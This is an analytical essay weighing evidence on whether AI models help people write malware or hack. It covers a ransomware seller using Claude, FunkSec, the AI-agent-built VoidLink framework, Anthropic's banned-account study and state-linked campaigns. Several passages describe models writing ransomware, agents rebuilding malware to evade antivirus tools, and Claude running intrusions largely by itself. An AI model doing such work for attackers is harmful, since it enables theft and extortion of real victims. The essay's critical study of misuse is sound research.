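Sophos' *AI in the underground* (covered that June in Palmer (2026), *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*) supports the finding that many forum users know little about the tools. They ask one another for help with basics such as access and setup. But since January 2026 Sophos has also seen more people offering to hire or partner with specialists who can use AI for them. This looks like the start of the secondary market that Hughes and colleagues said they would expect if the tools were useful. It also suggests that the people hiring could not get the results they wanted on their own.

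Sophos found several sellers advertising programs that supposedly generate malware, but did not test them. Such claims deserve little trust. For example, one forum administrator described using Claude Code to improve a tool for hiding malicious programs, but somebody else had posted almost the same words on X the day before.

Other companies' figures also show growing interest, but not who benefits. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* draws on more than 7,400 posts from forums and Telegram channels. According to BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026), at least seven forums now have threads dedicated to AI-powered attacks, which came up only in isolated posts before 2025, but full automation is still out of reach. The security company Flashpoint collected over 22 million posts about criminal uses of AI in the first half of 2026. Its analysts see more individuals running automated tools on their own machines,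 so they have less need to look for specialised AI services on public forums. If so, forums are becoming a less reliable guide to criminals' growing use of AI.

The finding that forum members had little interest in agents may already be out of date. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight saw a 67% increase in discussion of AI agents. Bitsight also found people on criminal forums selling an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen access to AI accounts. Hughes and colleagues had found no market for anything similar in their data up to the end of 2025.

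The clearest disagreement about beginners comes from McArdle of Trend Micro, who says in ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* that a complete novice can now vibe code "a reasonably okay malware". He also says that AI makes attackers at every skill level more capable. Both he and Hughes and colleagues could be right, because McArdle describes what a novice could do, while Hughes and colleagues looked at what forum members reported doing. A novice might be able to produce passable malware and still prefer a script that works better.

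The chat logs from Cisco Talos are useful evidence because the people in them were not writing for an audience. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers exposed the logs online by mistake, so the sample probably contains too many careless people. Cisco Talos agrees with Hughes and colleagues that existing skill largely determines what someone achieves with AI, but some of its cases are hard to classify as skilled or unskilled.

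One experienced bulk e-mail operator with only novice-to-intermediate programming skills left nearly all the engineering to a model, with instructions as short as "u do it". The resulting platform supported tens of millions of contact records, but its message authentication had a serious fault throughout the recorded period, and much of the model's work was fixing problems it had caused. Cisco Talos judged that AI had significantly expanded what the operator could do.

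Another, a French speaker with similar programming skills, used a model to turn published research on a known software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and other secrets. The files that Cisco Talos recovered contained data from 54 targets. Neither person was new to this kind of work, and the French speaker was already competent at running break-ins. But they couldn't write much of the software themselves, and a model may have replaced a programmer they would otherwise have had to hire.

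## Malware sellers who could not program without a model

Several cases from 2023 to 2026 come close to showing that language models let people write malware they could not have written alone. They include those of a ransomware seller in Britain, an unemployed man in Japan and a gang whose programmer was probably in Algeria. The public evidence in each case has a gap, and none of the cases involved a worm.

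### A ransomware seller in Britain

Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller in the United Kingdom who used the company's model, Claude, to develop ransomware and had been active on three criminal forums since at least January 2025. The seller charged $400 for the ransomware alone, $800 for the ransomware with tools for managing victims and controlling infected machines, and $1,200 for a separate program for hiding other software from antivirus scanners.

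Anthropic judged that the ransomware seller appeared unable to write the encryption or the parts that evaded security software, or to fix faults, without Claude's help. Encryption and evasion are core components of the product, so if Anthropic is right, Claude enabled someone who could not write ransomware to sell it.

Anthropic saw the product grow from basic encryption into a package with its own control system as the seller kept giving Claude directions. It also found the seller's advertisements, including a first offer dated 17 January 2025, and analysed what the malware was built to do. If Claude wrote the version on sale that January, a model from 2024 could write such malware.

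Anthropic doesn't explain how it judged the ransomware seller's skill from these observations. Elsewhere in the report, it supports a similar judgement about North Koreans in remote programming jobs with reconstructed examples of their questions, such as how to use Outlook and what a smiley face meant. For the ransomware seller it shows only forum posts, so outsiders have to trust its reading of conversations they cannot see.

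The judgement is hard to check because asking for help does not prove that someone needs it. A competent programmer in a hurry might also ask Claude to write every component and fix every error. Stronger evidence would be a question no programmer would ask, or a simple bug the seller could not fix until Claude explained it. Anthropic may have such evidence, but it hasn't published any.

Anthropic's wording also becomes firmer over the course of the report. At first the seller "appears" unable to do the work, but the discussion of implications describes people who "cannot" implement basic encryption and says that AI has "effectively removed" the barrier to developing ransomware. That is a large conclusion to draw from one seller. Anthropic has since gone further, according to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026).

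Anthropic names no victims and gives no figures for sales or income. It says that the seller was "successfully marketing" the packages, but advertisements don't show that anyone bought them. It calls the ransomware capable and says that such tools can get past security products, but does not describe a test against any. Anthropic banned the seller's account, and it is unknown whether the seller stayed in business with another model.

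Claude may have supplied the programming, but the seller apparently knew where criminals shop. They ran a hidden website, offered products at three prices and promoted them with demonstration videos.

### A Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows

A shorter case in the same report, titled "No-code malware development campaign", describes a Russian-speaking developer who used Claude to write malware that stole data and took screenshots. The malware was disguised as Zoom or as cryptocurrency trading software. Anthropic found that the developer had strong knowledge of Windows internals but left most of the implementation to Claude.

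The label "no-code" is misleading because it describes how the developer worked rather than what they were able to do. Claude seems to have helped an already capable developer work faster. But the case makes Anthropic's assessment of the British seller somewhat more believable, because it shows that the company's analysts do not treat everyone who relies heavily on Claude as unskilled.

Within two hours of Claude producing the code, copies of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks files against many antivirus programs. The uploads came from Russia, Ukraine and the UK, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the malware may have been used against victims. That is plausible, but malware authors also upload their own work to see whether antivirus programs recognise it. Anthropic does not report a confirmed victim.

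### The Tokyo conviction of 2024

Ryuki Hayashi is a better-documented example of a beginner. Tokyo police arrested him in May 2024, when he was 25, unemployed and living in Kawasaki. The Japan News' *Japanese arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) reports that investigators believed he had built the program on his home computer and smartphone by combining answers from several AI systems. The program, which he made in March 2023, was meant to encrypt data and demand cryptocurrency.

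La Nación's *Arrestan en Tokio a un hombre acusado de crear un virus informático* (2024) says Hayashi had no previous programming experience. According to Arab News, he admitted the allegations and said he had wanted to "earn easy money". He thought he could do anything with AI. Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* adds that he claimed to have finished the code in under six hours.

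In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court found him guilty of creating a computer virus and sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. Prosecutors had asked for a four-year prison sentence. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) relays a report that this was the country's first conviction for a crime involving generative AI.

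The conviction establishes that Hayashi made the program, but how well it worked is less clear. CyberInsider's *Tokyo police arrest man for creating ransomware using AI* describes it as capable of encryption. It is unclear from the public accounts who established this, or whether the files could be unlocked again. Victims would have no reason to pay if they could not. La Nación reports that police did not think Hayashi had ever used the program.

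Hayashi may have understated his experience, as Jan de Wit may have in the Kournikova case, but nothing has emerged to suggest that Hayashi did. If the reports are right, he is the clearest public example of someone who could not program and got malicious code from chatbots, using the models of early 2023.

The case came to court because Japan punishes people for creating such a program, even if they never use it. In a country that punishes only attacks, someone like Hayashi would not appear in court records. Many more people could have made malware with a model and never used it, though police said at the time that they had dealt with very few cases of malware made with AI.

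### Japanese teenagers and ChatGPT

Later Japanese cases did more damage, but they are weaker evidence that language models let people who can't program take up cybercrime. In February 2025, police arrested three boys aged 14, 15 and 16 over fraudulent contracts with the phone company Rakuten Mobile. The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025) reports that they are believed to have bought more than 3 billion usernames and passwords through Telegram. They used their own program to sign up for phone lines automatically, and allegedly resold the lines for cryptocurrency worth 7.5 million yen.

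Accounts differ on how much ChatGPT contributed. AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using AI to create illegal phone contracts* (2025) says that the boys allegedly developed the program with ChatGPT, while The Star describes the program as the boys' creation and mentions that they also used ChatGPT. Neither account shows whether they could have written it without help. The program evidently worked, but it would have been of little use without the stolen passwords.

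In December 2025 police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over an attack on the company that runs Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. According to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025), he took about 7.25 million membership records with a program he had created using ChatGPT. He admitted the charges and told investigators that finding vulnerabilities in systems was fun. He sounds like a hobbyist rather than a novice, although his statement doesn't show what training he had. Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reports that police arrested a second young man in July 2026, while the first was still going through a juvenile court hearing. The second denied some of the allegations.

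Another boy's skill is easier to establish. On 4 November 2025, a 15-year-old cancelled 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service, which had to suspend operations briefly. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* says that he had been learning to program since about the fourth grade, and that he found the flaw he exploited himself by studying the service's data traffic. Both that article and The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* say that he then turned to ChatGPT for a program to automate the attack. Someone who can find such a flaw could probably have written the program too, so ChatGPT most likely saved him time.

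As the reports describe them, these programs ran on the boys' own computers and sent requests to a company's server. Newspapers have fairly called some of them malicious, but they were not malware in the usual sense, because they did not have to run unnoticed on a stranger's machine, survive an antivirus scan or install themselves anywhere. This makes them much easier to write than ransomware, let alone a worm.

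### A "non-specialist" in Seoul

In October 2026, police in Seoul announced their first arrests over a large AI-assisted hacking operation. They suspect seven people of stealing about 8.2 million personal records from about 90 organisations, including hospitals, universities and golf courses. 유 (2026) presented the case in *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* as "anyone can hack" becoming reality, because the alleged ringleader had not studied information technology.

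The 32-year-old was a former security professional, although a reader who saw only the headline would take him for a newcomer. His degree was in arts and sports, and he told investigators that he taught himself from YouTube videos and blogs. But 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, reports that he also carried out simulated attacks at a security company from 2019 to 2022. Police said that he learned to hack in that job, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026).

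The case is better evidence about speed. The break-ins began in September 2025, and at first he looked for weaknesses with an ordinary website scanner. At the end of August 2026 he started using an AI coding agent and a system that carries out test break-ins automatically. He allegedly got into 60 companies in the next 44 days, or roughly 40 a month. That leaves about 30 for the previous year, or two to three a month.

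The sixteenfold increase may overstate the AI's effect, since he also had a year of practice by then and police may have found recent break-ins more easily than old ones. Even so, the AI tools probably account for a large part of it. Police said an attack on this scale would once have needed a whole hacking group. The gang demanded a combined 360 million won from 38 of the victims, according to The Korea Times. No court had yet tried the ringleader when police announced the case, and the published accounts describe break-ins and data theft, not malware he wrote.

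### FunkSec

FunkSec was a ransomware gang that appeared in late 2024 and listed more than 85 victims that December, more than any other gang. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) concluded that inexperienced people probably ran most of the operation and that an AI model had probably helped to write its ransomware. Unlike Hayashi, the gang attacked real organisations. It also left samples that outside researchers could analyse, which the British seller did not.

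The group showed several signs of inexperience. One member asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data. Another posted screenshots that revealed he was in Algeria and left them up after an associate warned him. The ransomware also repeated work for no reason. Its routine for encrypting everything in a folder appeared in five places, while a typical program would call it once. The repetition could have come from pasting together a model's answers without understanding them, but beginners wrote repetitive code before language models existed.

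Check Point Research's main evidence for AI help is that the comments in the gang's code (notes for human readers) were in perfect English, while its members otherwise wrote very basic English. But a model could have added the comments after someone wrote the program. The gang's own statements are better evidence. It linked the ransomware's development to AI and released a chatbot for criminal use. However, Zezula (2025), in *Decrypted*, reports that the gang put AI's share of its operations at only about 20%. Criminals who want to look skilled have a reason to understate that figure, and it is unclear what a percentage of operations measures.

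The product improved quickly, with new versions sometimes only days apart. The gang boasted that only three antivirus programs detected version 1.5, and Check Point Research confirmed that the count was correct at the time of upload. But Zezula, a malware researcher at Gen, which makes Avast antivirus, found that samples of the ransomware "mostly fail to work". Some of them depended on downloading a picture from a public image-sharing site.

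The ransomware must have worked sometimes, because Avast's researchers made a tool to unlock files and worked with police to help victims use it. How often it worked is unknown. Zezula counted 113 victims on the gang's website, but the first was listed on 4 December 2024, before any known copy of the ransomware appeared. A partial source file appeared on 15 December and the first finished sample on 31 December. Zezula assumes that the gang began by stealing data and threatening to publish it, and added encryption later. If so, much of the December victim count that made FunkSec famous did not come from AI-written ransomware.

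Some of those victims may not have been FunkSec's, since Check Point Research found that the gang had recycled data from older leaks. Bitdefender argued in *FunkSec* that using AI did not in itself make the gang remarkable. The last known victim dates from March 2025, and by July Avast considered the ransomware dead and had released its unlocking tool to everyone.

The FunkSec case is evidence that models make it somewhat easier for unskilled people to start writing malware. People who seem to have known little produced ransomware that occasionally worked, and a model probably helped them. But nobody outside the gang knows what its programmer had studied or could have written without a model, and the ransomware was poor.

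### What a kit or a hired programmer could have done

Hayashi wanted easy money, and a ransomware kit would probably have suited him better than a program he could not repair. Criminals were already selling such kits to people who could not write ransomware themselves. A chatbot was free, though, and he did not have to find and trust a criminal supplier to use it. Either way, he would still have had to get the ransomware onto somebody's computer, and there is no sign that he knew how.

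Check Point Research thinks that FunkSec mostly wanted attention, and the gang was offering its ransomware to other criminals under its own name. Someone else's ransomware would have been less useful for that, although FunkSec, too, would have done better with it if encrypting files had been its main aim.

The British seller had an even stronger reason to want original code. Customers have little reason to buy a copy of a kit they can get elsewhere, and antivirus companies are more likely to recognise a copy. A programmer could have written something new, but would have wanted wages or a share of the income. At $400 to $1,200 a sale, with no known buyers, the business might not have earned enough to pay one. Claude may have made a small, doubtful venture cheap enough to try. That would be an entry effect even though a programmer could have done the same work, because this seller might never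 have hired one.

No kit would have been available for the Bandai Channel attack, because the program exploited a flaw that the boy had just found in one company's system, and he was skilled enough not to need one. The Seoul suspect did use ready-made tools, first the scanner and then the automated system, so in his case the AI was itself a kind of kit, which worked faster when the user had training.

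None of these programs is known to have spread by itself. The British seller's ransomware could encrypt files in shared network folders, which may be on other computers, but doing so does not copy the program to those computers or run it there. It could also insert its code into other programs, which is how many early viruses spread, though Anthropic does not report that it moved between computers. FunkSec's ransomware searched the drives of the computer it was on. Journalists have called Hayashi's program a virus, but they describe only encryption and a ransom demand.

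None of these people made a worm, but that is weak evidence that they could not have made one with a model's help, because they had little reason to want one. A ransomware seller's customers choose their own victims, and the Japanese teenagers each targeted a single company. A worm would also have been harder for them to get right. Someone who cannot program can still test ransomware on a spare computer by checking whether the files lock and unlock. That test would not show whether a worm would work on unfamiliar machines, and Daniel Kaye's version of Mirai failed on those.

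## VoidLink, a malware framework written by one developer with an AI agent

By most accounts, the developer of VoidLink already knew how malware works, so the case mainly shows what an AI agent can do for a skilled person. VoidLink is a framework for attacking Linux computers, especially the cloud servers that companies rent to run their software. It has a program that hides on the victim's machine, a control panel for the operator and a set of plug-ins for particular tasks.

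Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (13 January 2026) described the framework from samples its analysts had found in December 2025. They counted 37 plug-ins and judged VoidLink far more advanced than typical Linux malware. They attributed it to "developers", in the plural, who knew several programming languages and understood operating systems in depth. The analysts later said they had at first thought a coordinated team had built it over several months.

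### The leaked planning files

Check Point Research's analysts changed their minds within a week. *VoidLink* (2026) explains that the developer had left a folder open to the public on a server. It contained source code, test reports and plans for three teams of programmers. But the malware was growing much faster than planned, and the analysts concluded that a language model had written the plans and that the three teams did not exist. The developer had used TRAE, a commercial programming tool with a built-in AI agent, made by the Chinese company ByteDance. The security company S2W also described the exposed server and identified the same tool.

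The earliest plan is dated 27 November 2025. A test report from 4 December, a week later, describes a working program of more than 88,000 lines. Somebody had also uploaded a compiled version to VirusTotal by then, so the leaked files are not the only evidence for the date.

The developer decided what the framework should do, supplied a small amount of existing code and set rules for the new code. The agent drew up a detailed plan, then wrote and tested the program in stages while the developer reviewed the results. Check Point Research's analysts gave the leaked plan to an agent themselves, and it produced code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. This supports their account of who did what, but it doesn't test how quickly VoidLink was developed, because the analysts skipped the design stage and did not report how long a complete version would take.

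In January, Check Point Research wrote that one person was "likely" behind the project. In March, it stated this as fact but gave no new evidence for it. The three teams were imaginary, but the developer could still have worked with one or two other people.

### Where the 30 weeks come from

The March report says that what "normally would have been a 30-week engineering effort across three teams" took less than a week. The 30 weeks come from a schedule that the language model wrote for imaginary teams, so the comparison is not a measured speed-up. In January, Check Point Research had presented the figure as part of the plan, but the March report presents it as the time such work normally takes. The earliest plan allowed only 20 weeks.

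The one week is also not comparable to the 30, because it covers only the time the developer took to reach a first working version, whereas the 30 weeks cover the whole plan. In mid-January, Check Point Research still described most components as nearly complete and one networking feature as not fully implemented. Cisco Talos puts the reported development time at around two months.

Cisco Talos also knows of victims from September 2025, two months before the earliest plan. It thinks version 1.0 infected them and the leaked documents are about version 2.0. If that is right, the developer spent the widely reported week rebuilding something that already existed in some form, which is easier than inventing it.

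The same evidence gives very different ratios depending on which figures are compared. Thirty weeks against one is a factor of 30, while 20 weeks against two months is a factor of little more than 2. If each imaginary team had one member, the 30-week plan would amount to 90 weeks of work, and a reader could claim a factor of 90.

None of these numbers measures uplift, because nobody knows how long this developer would have taken without the agent. The plan shows little beyond the size of the project the developer had in mind. The analysts' judgements are better evidence that the work was fast. Before it saw the plans, Check Point Research thought the code was months of work by a team, and Cisco Talos thinks a small team without an AI tool would have struggled to finish in two months. These are educated guesses, but they agree, and they come from people who regularly analyse malware.

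### Measured speed-ups of ordinary programmers

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, which the VoidLink case does not show. It asked experienced open-source programmers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a second experiment, which began that August, tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had taken part before and 4% less for new recruits, but both of these results are also compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

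Studies inside companies have found clearer gains. They usually count pull requests, which are batches of changes that a programmer submits to a shared project and colleagues merge if they approve. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimated that Microsoft engineers who took up coding agents merged about 24% more pull requests between January and April 2026 than they otherwise would have. The engineers already had other AI tools, so the estimate covers only what the agents added. In weeks when they used an agent on five or more days, they merged about 50% more than in weeks when they did not use one. But the engineers chose when to use the agents, and may have used them most when the work was easy. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells such tools.

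*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest average gain. The study covered 802 developers at a software company whose management had set a goal of doubling output. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and took about nine months to double their earlier output. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its use, so He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

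VoidLink's developer probably gained more from AI than these programmers did. A study by He and colleagues found larger gains in newer code and almost none in old code. It also found that the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled as people struggled to check what the AI had written. Someone working alone on new malware has little old code to maintain and no colleagues who must approve each change. A speed-up well above twofold is therefore plausible, but a 30-fold speed-up would be 15 times the largest average in these studies.

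Some individual estimates come closer. METR (2026) also examined 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff had done with Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that the tool had made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on those tasks. But METR used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The 30-week estimate came from a language model too, although METR at least asked how long one experienced engineer would take. METR's method also leaves out any task for which the staff thought Claude Code would be no use.

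A count of lines, such as VoidLink's 88,000, can exaggerate progress because an agent can write a lot of code that adds little to the finished product. A count of commits, the small changes that programmers save along the way, can exaggerate it too. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who found smaller gains from AI tools in completed projects and releases than in commits. The choice of measure matters throughout this research. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the literature and found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. They concluded that AI assistants can help but that the evidence does not support one answer for every setting.

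### How much the developer had to know

Everyone in these workplace studies already worked in software development, so the results provide no evidence about novices. VoidLink doesn't either if its developer was an expert. Check Point Research attributes the result to deep security knowledge and a disciplined way of working, and contrasts this approach with that of forum users who simply ask a chatbot for malware.

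The agent could build what the plan described, but someone had to know what to put in it. A person who has never attacked a cloud server would not know which features an attacker needs there, or which of the agent's suggestions were pointless. They might also accept a program that passed its tests but failed on a real victim's machine. If the developer used their knowledge to make these judgments, the agent sped up their work by doing much of the typing and debugging, but it did not replace their expertise.

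Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) reached a similar view four days before the leak became public. The security company thought it 70% to 80% likely that AI had helped, and that a skilled developer had supplied the design and security expertise while AI produced routine parts. The leak confirmed that AI had helped but showed that the agent had done much more than the routine parts, which makes Sysdig's estimate of the human contribution less convincing too.

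Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* disagrees about how much expertise was necessary. Elastic's analysts obtained a second set of leaked files, which contain the development history of the part of VoidLink that hides the malware. The files include ten successive versions of one component and signs that someone tested the code on real systems. Elastic thinks the person set the requirements and reported errors, while the model wrote and fixed the code. It concludes that people with "moderate Linux knowledge" can now make concealment software that used to take years of specialist experience. This would be an entry effect for people who already understand the subject, not for novices.

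Sysdig treated the precise Chinese comments in the source code as a sign of a human expert, but Elastic Security Labs thought many comments read like a model's explanations to a learner. If a model wrote them, they are weak evidence of what the developer knew. The developer's full conversation with the agent would be much more useful, but Check Point Research recovered only parts of the instructions.

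Check Point's researchers emphasise that the developer was capable, while a post on the company's blog says that AI lowers the barrier to highly complex attacks. Both can be true if the barrier is the one between a lone expert and a well-funded group. Someone who could already write malware, but would never have spent years building a framework this broad, can now build one. For that person, the distinction between speeding up work and lowering the barrier to entry becomes less clear, though it still holds for someone who could not have written any malware at all.

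The case could matter more for beginners if they can reuse the developer's plan. Check Point Research's analysts found that the detailed plan made the results fairly reproducible, so part of the developer's expertise is now in documents that another person could give to an agent. Mirai's source code gave people a similar head start. But experts carried out the reproduction, and it is unknown whether a novice could do it.

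### Disputes about quality and evidence of use

In *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, Downing was less impressed with the workmanship. The program contained long diagnostic messages that professional malware authors normally remove, and its numbered start-up stages skipped one number and used another twice. Downing took this as evidence that the developer had barely checked the agent's output. He still considered the malware fully functional and thought that the skill barrier had fallen.

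Some of the untidiness may be there because the code was unfinished. Downing examined a file listed in Check Point Research's first report, which described many of the samples as unfinished builds. Check Point Research also found a plug-in that could not work because it was compiled for a Mac. Cisco Talos calls VoidLink a "near-production-ready proof of concept", while Downing insists that it is not a proof of concept at all. They seem to disagree more about how finished it was than about what it could do.

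Check Point Research had seen no infections when it first described VoidLink. In February, Cisco Talos reported that a group it calls UAT-9921 had used the framework against several victims between September 2025 and January 2026. Most were technology companies, and some were in financial services. Cisco Talos thinks the group has been active since at least 2019, and found that its members had the source code for parts of VoidLink. The developer may therefore have been a member of the group or someone its members knew. The group did not appear to use AI to carry out the break-ins.

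Cisco Talos could not rule out that the break-ins were authorised security exercises. VoidLink records every action and gives its users different levels of access, which would suit a client that has to satisfy lawyers and managers. Elastic Security Labs treats two internet addresses in the developer's instructions for the malware as signs of real use. This is weaker evidence, since one address belongs to VoidLink's own control server and the developer may have been testing on their own machines.

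One of the 37 plug-ins was a worm module, designed to spread by itself to other computers. Check Point Research lists the module but doesn't report a test of it, and Cisco Talos describes UAT-9921's members scanning for new targets themselves instead of having the malware do it, so it is unknown whether the module worked outside the developer's own systems. A developer as knowledgeable as Check Point Research describes could probably have written a simple worm, or adapted a published one, without an agent.

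## What AI developers report about state and criminal users

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can often read the requests of people who misuse their models, whereas Check Point Research recovered only fragments of what VoidLink's developer asked for. All three AI developers say in their threat reports that AI saves attackers time. Anthropic and Google also argue that it lowers the skill an attack requires, but few, if any, of the attackers they describe clearly lacked skill.

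### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers excluded banned accounts that lacked enough detail to show which techniques the user was working on. They summarised each remaining user's activity and matched the summaries to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

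Most of these people used AI to prepare attacks rather than to carry them out. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, 560 of the 832 (67.3%) used it to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network they had already broken into.

The 67.3% is based on ATT&CK's category for malware development, which is broad. Guru and colleagues applied it to code that runs inside other programs, but also to tools for managing online accounts automatically, which most people would not call malware. The figure also counts everyone who worked on malware with Claude, whether or not the malware ever ran. It is a share of a selected group, and the selection probably removed many beginners who got nowhere, because someone who asks for a virus, gets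 a refusal and gives up leaves little to match to a catalogue.

The phone company Verizon included results from eleven months of Anthropic's data in its yearly study of security breaches, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). For the typical observation, analysts already knew of 55 pieces of malware that did the same thing. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. CGTN (2026) quotes Verizon's conclusion that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", and its warning that this might already be out of date.

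One would expect familiar techniques from a speed effect, but they don't rule out an entry effect. A beginner who builds an ordinary password stealer with Claude is new to malware even if 55 similar programs exist. The figure suggests that many of these users could have looked for an existing program instead, which would reduce Claude's uplift. The size of that reduction depends on whether they could have obtained any of the 55, since analysts know of plenty of malware that nobody sells or gives away.

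### The rise in risk scores

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They think the increase suggests that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations with less effort.

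Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic got better at noticing serious misuse, the share of serious users would go up even if nobody had changed their behaviour. Better models could have a similar effect, because the score includes the model's contribution. A person who made the same requests in both halves of the year might score higher in the second half because a newer version of Claude did more of the work. The rise would then partly reflect Claude giving more help to the same people.

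Requests for help finding valid accounts inside a network were 8.9% more common in the second half of the year, while requests for help developing malware and other tools were 12% less common. Guru and colleagues write that more people of low and middling skill were using models in live break-ins, which only a small high-risk group had done before. This is their most direct evidence that AI lets people do things they previously could not, but they give no figure for the increase.

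Guru and colleagues also found that a user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. They conclude that the people who get the most uplift from AI are not necessarily more skilled than the others.

That may be true, but a score that adds the model's contribution to the impact can't show it. If an expert gets 10 points for Claude's contribution and 30 for impact, and a beginner gets 30 and 10, both score 40, even though Claude helped the beginner far more and the expert did far more damage. The score also doesn't estimate what either would have managed without Claude, so it measures how worrying a case looks rather than uplift in the usual sense.

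### What a count of techniques measures

The finding most relevant to beginners seems to be that the least skilled users in the study employed about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic says the gap is narrow because AI can now perform highly technical tasks on a person's behalf. Guru and colleagues add that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have been a sign of a mature and well-funded operation.

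The count of techniques may reflect Claude's knowledge more than the user's. A beginner who asks for a program that steals passwords might get one that uses a dozen catalogued techniques, none of which the beginner could name. An expert who has already written a similar program and wants help with only one faulty part might show a single technique, so the count would make the beginner look like the more skilled attacker. It would also miss the expert's other work, because Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude.

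Malware kits had the same effect long before language models. Jan de Wit only used a kit to make the Kournikova worm, but an analyst who counted the worm's techniques would have credited them all to him. The comparison with five years ago therefore needs a figure for what unskilled people were doing with kits then, and Guru and colleagues don't give one.

In November 2025, Anthropic exposed an espionage campaign in which Claude carried out much of the hacking by itself. Anthropic gave the group behind it the maximum risk score of 100, but the group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of users whom Anthropic rated as medium risk. Guru and colleagues sensibly conclude that the number of techniques is a poor guide to danger. For the same reason, a gap of four techniques is weak evidence that the least skilled users have nearly caught up with the most skilled.

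Anthropic could probably produce a better test from the same accounts by dividing the 560 people who worked on malware by skill and reporting how many in each group ended up with a program that ran. That would show whether beginners got that far, though not what they could have done without Claude.

### Whether sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers

Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) went further, arguing under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state hackers and individuals. It supports this with cases from December 2025 to August 2026, which Anthropic chose because they were notable rather than typical. None of the hackers in these cases used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

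If the claim is right, at least some of the people in these cases should have been unsophisticated, but the Russian group was sophisticated. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected to Ukraine's government or its military drones. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and rebuilt it if they did. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise a tool, and Anthropic thinks they may now gain much less. The added speed is worrying, but it helped people who were already among the world's more capable hackers.

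The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it, also had criminal experience. One ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Another collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

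Anthropic says that these operators often may not have understood the systems they had broken into, and left the details to the AI. The AI therefore did more than speed up their work. Someone who knows how to use a stolen password, but not how a particular company stores its data, can now steal from that company. This expands what existing criminals can do, but it doesn't show that AI turned anyone into a criminal hacker.

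A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in Changsha, comes closer to fitting the claim. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates studying computer and communication engineering. The group had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and the group used its own lab to confirm several flaws in a major security product. The hackers targeted roughly fifty organisations and stole student records from an education company.

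Finding flaws in security products is usually work for experienced specialists, so Claude may have given these students results years beyond their training. But at least one of them already had some training, from an internship at a Chinese security company, and was interviewing at another such company for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic doesn't describe the other members' backgrounds.

The best candidate for an unsophisticated attacker is a lone French speaker who hacked for political reasons. In the spring of 2026 this person attacked 42 targets, made up of European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got into at least 14. They used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and it worked on at least four sites. They also built a search engine for tens of millions of rows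 of personal data, so that visitors could look up people connected to the political movement the attacker opposed.

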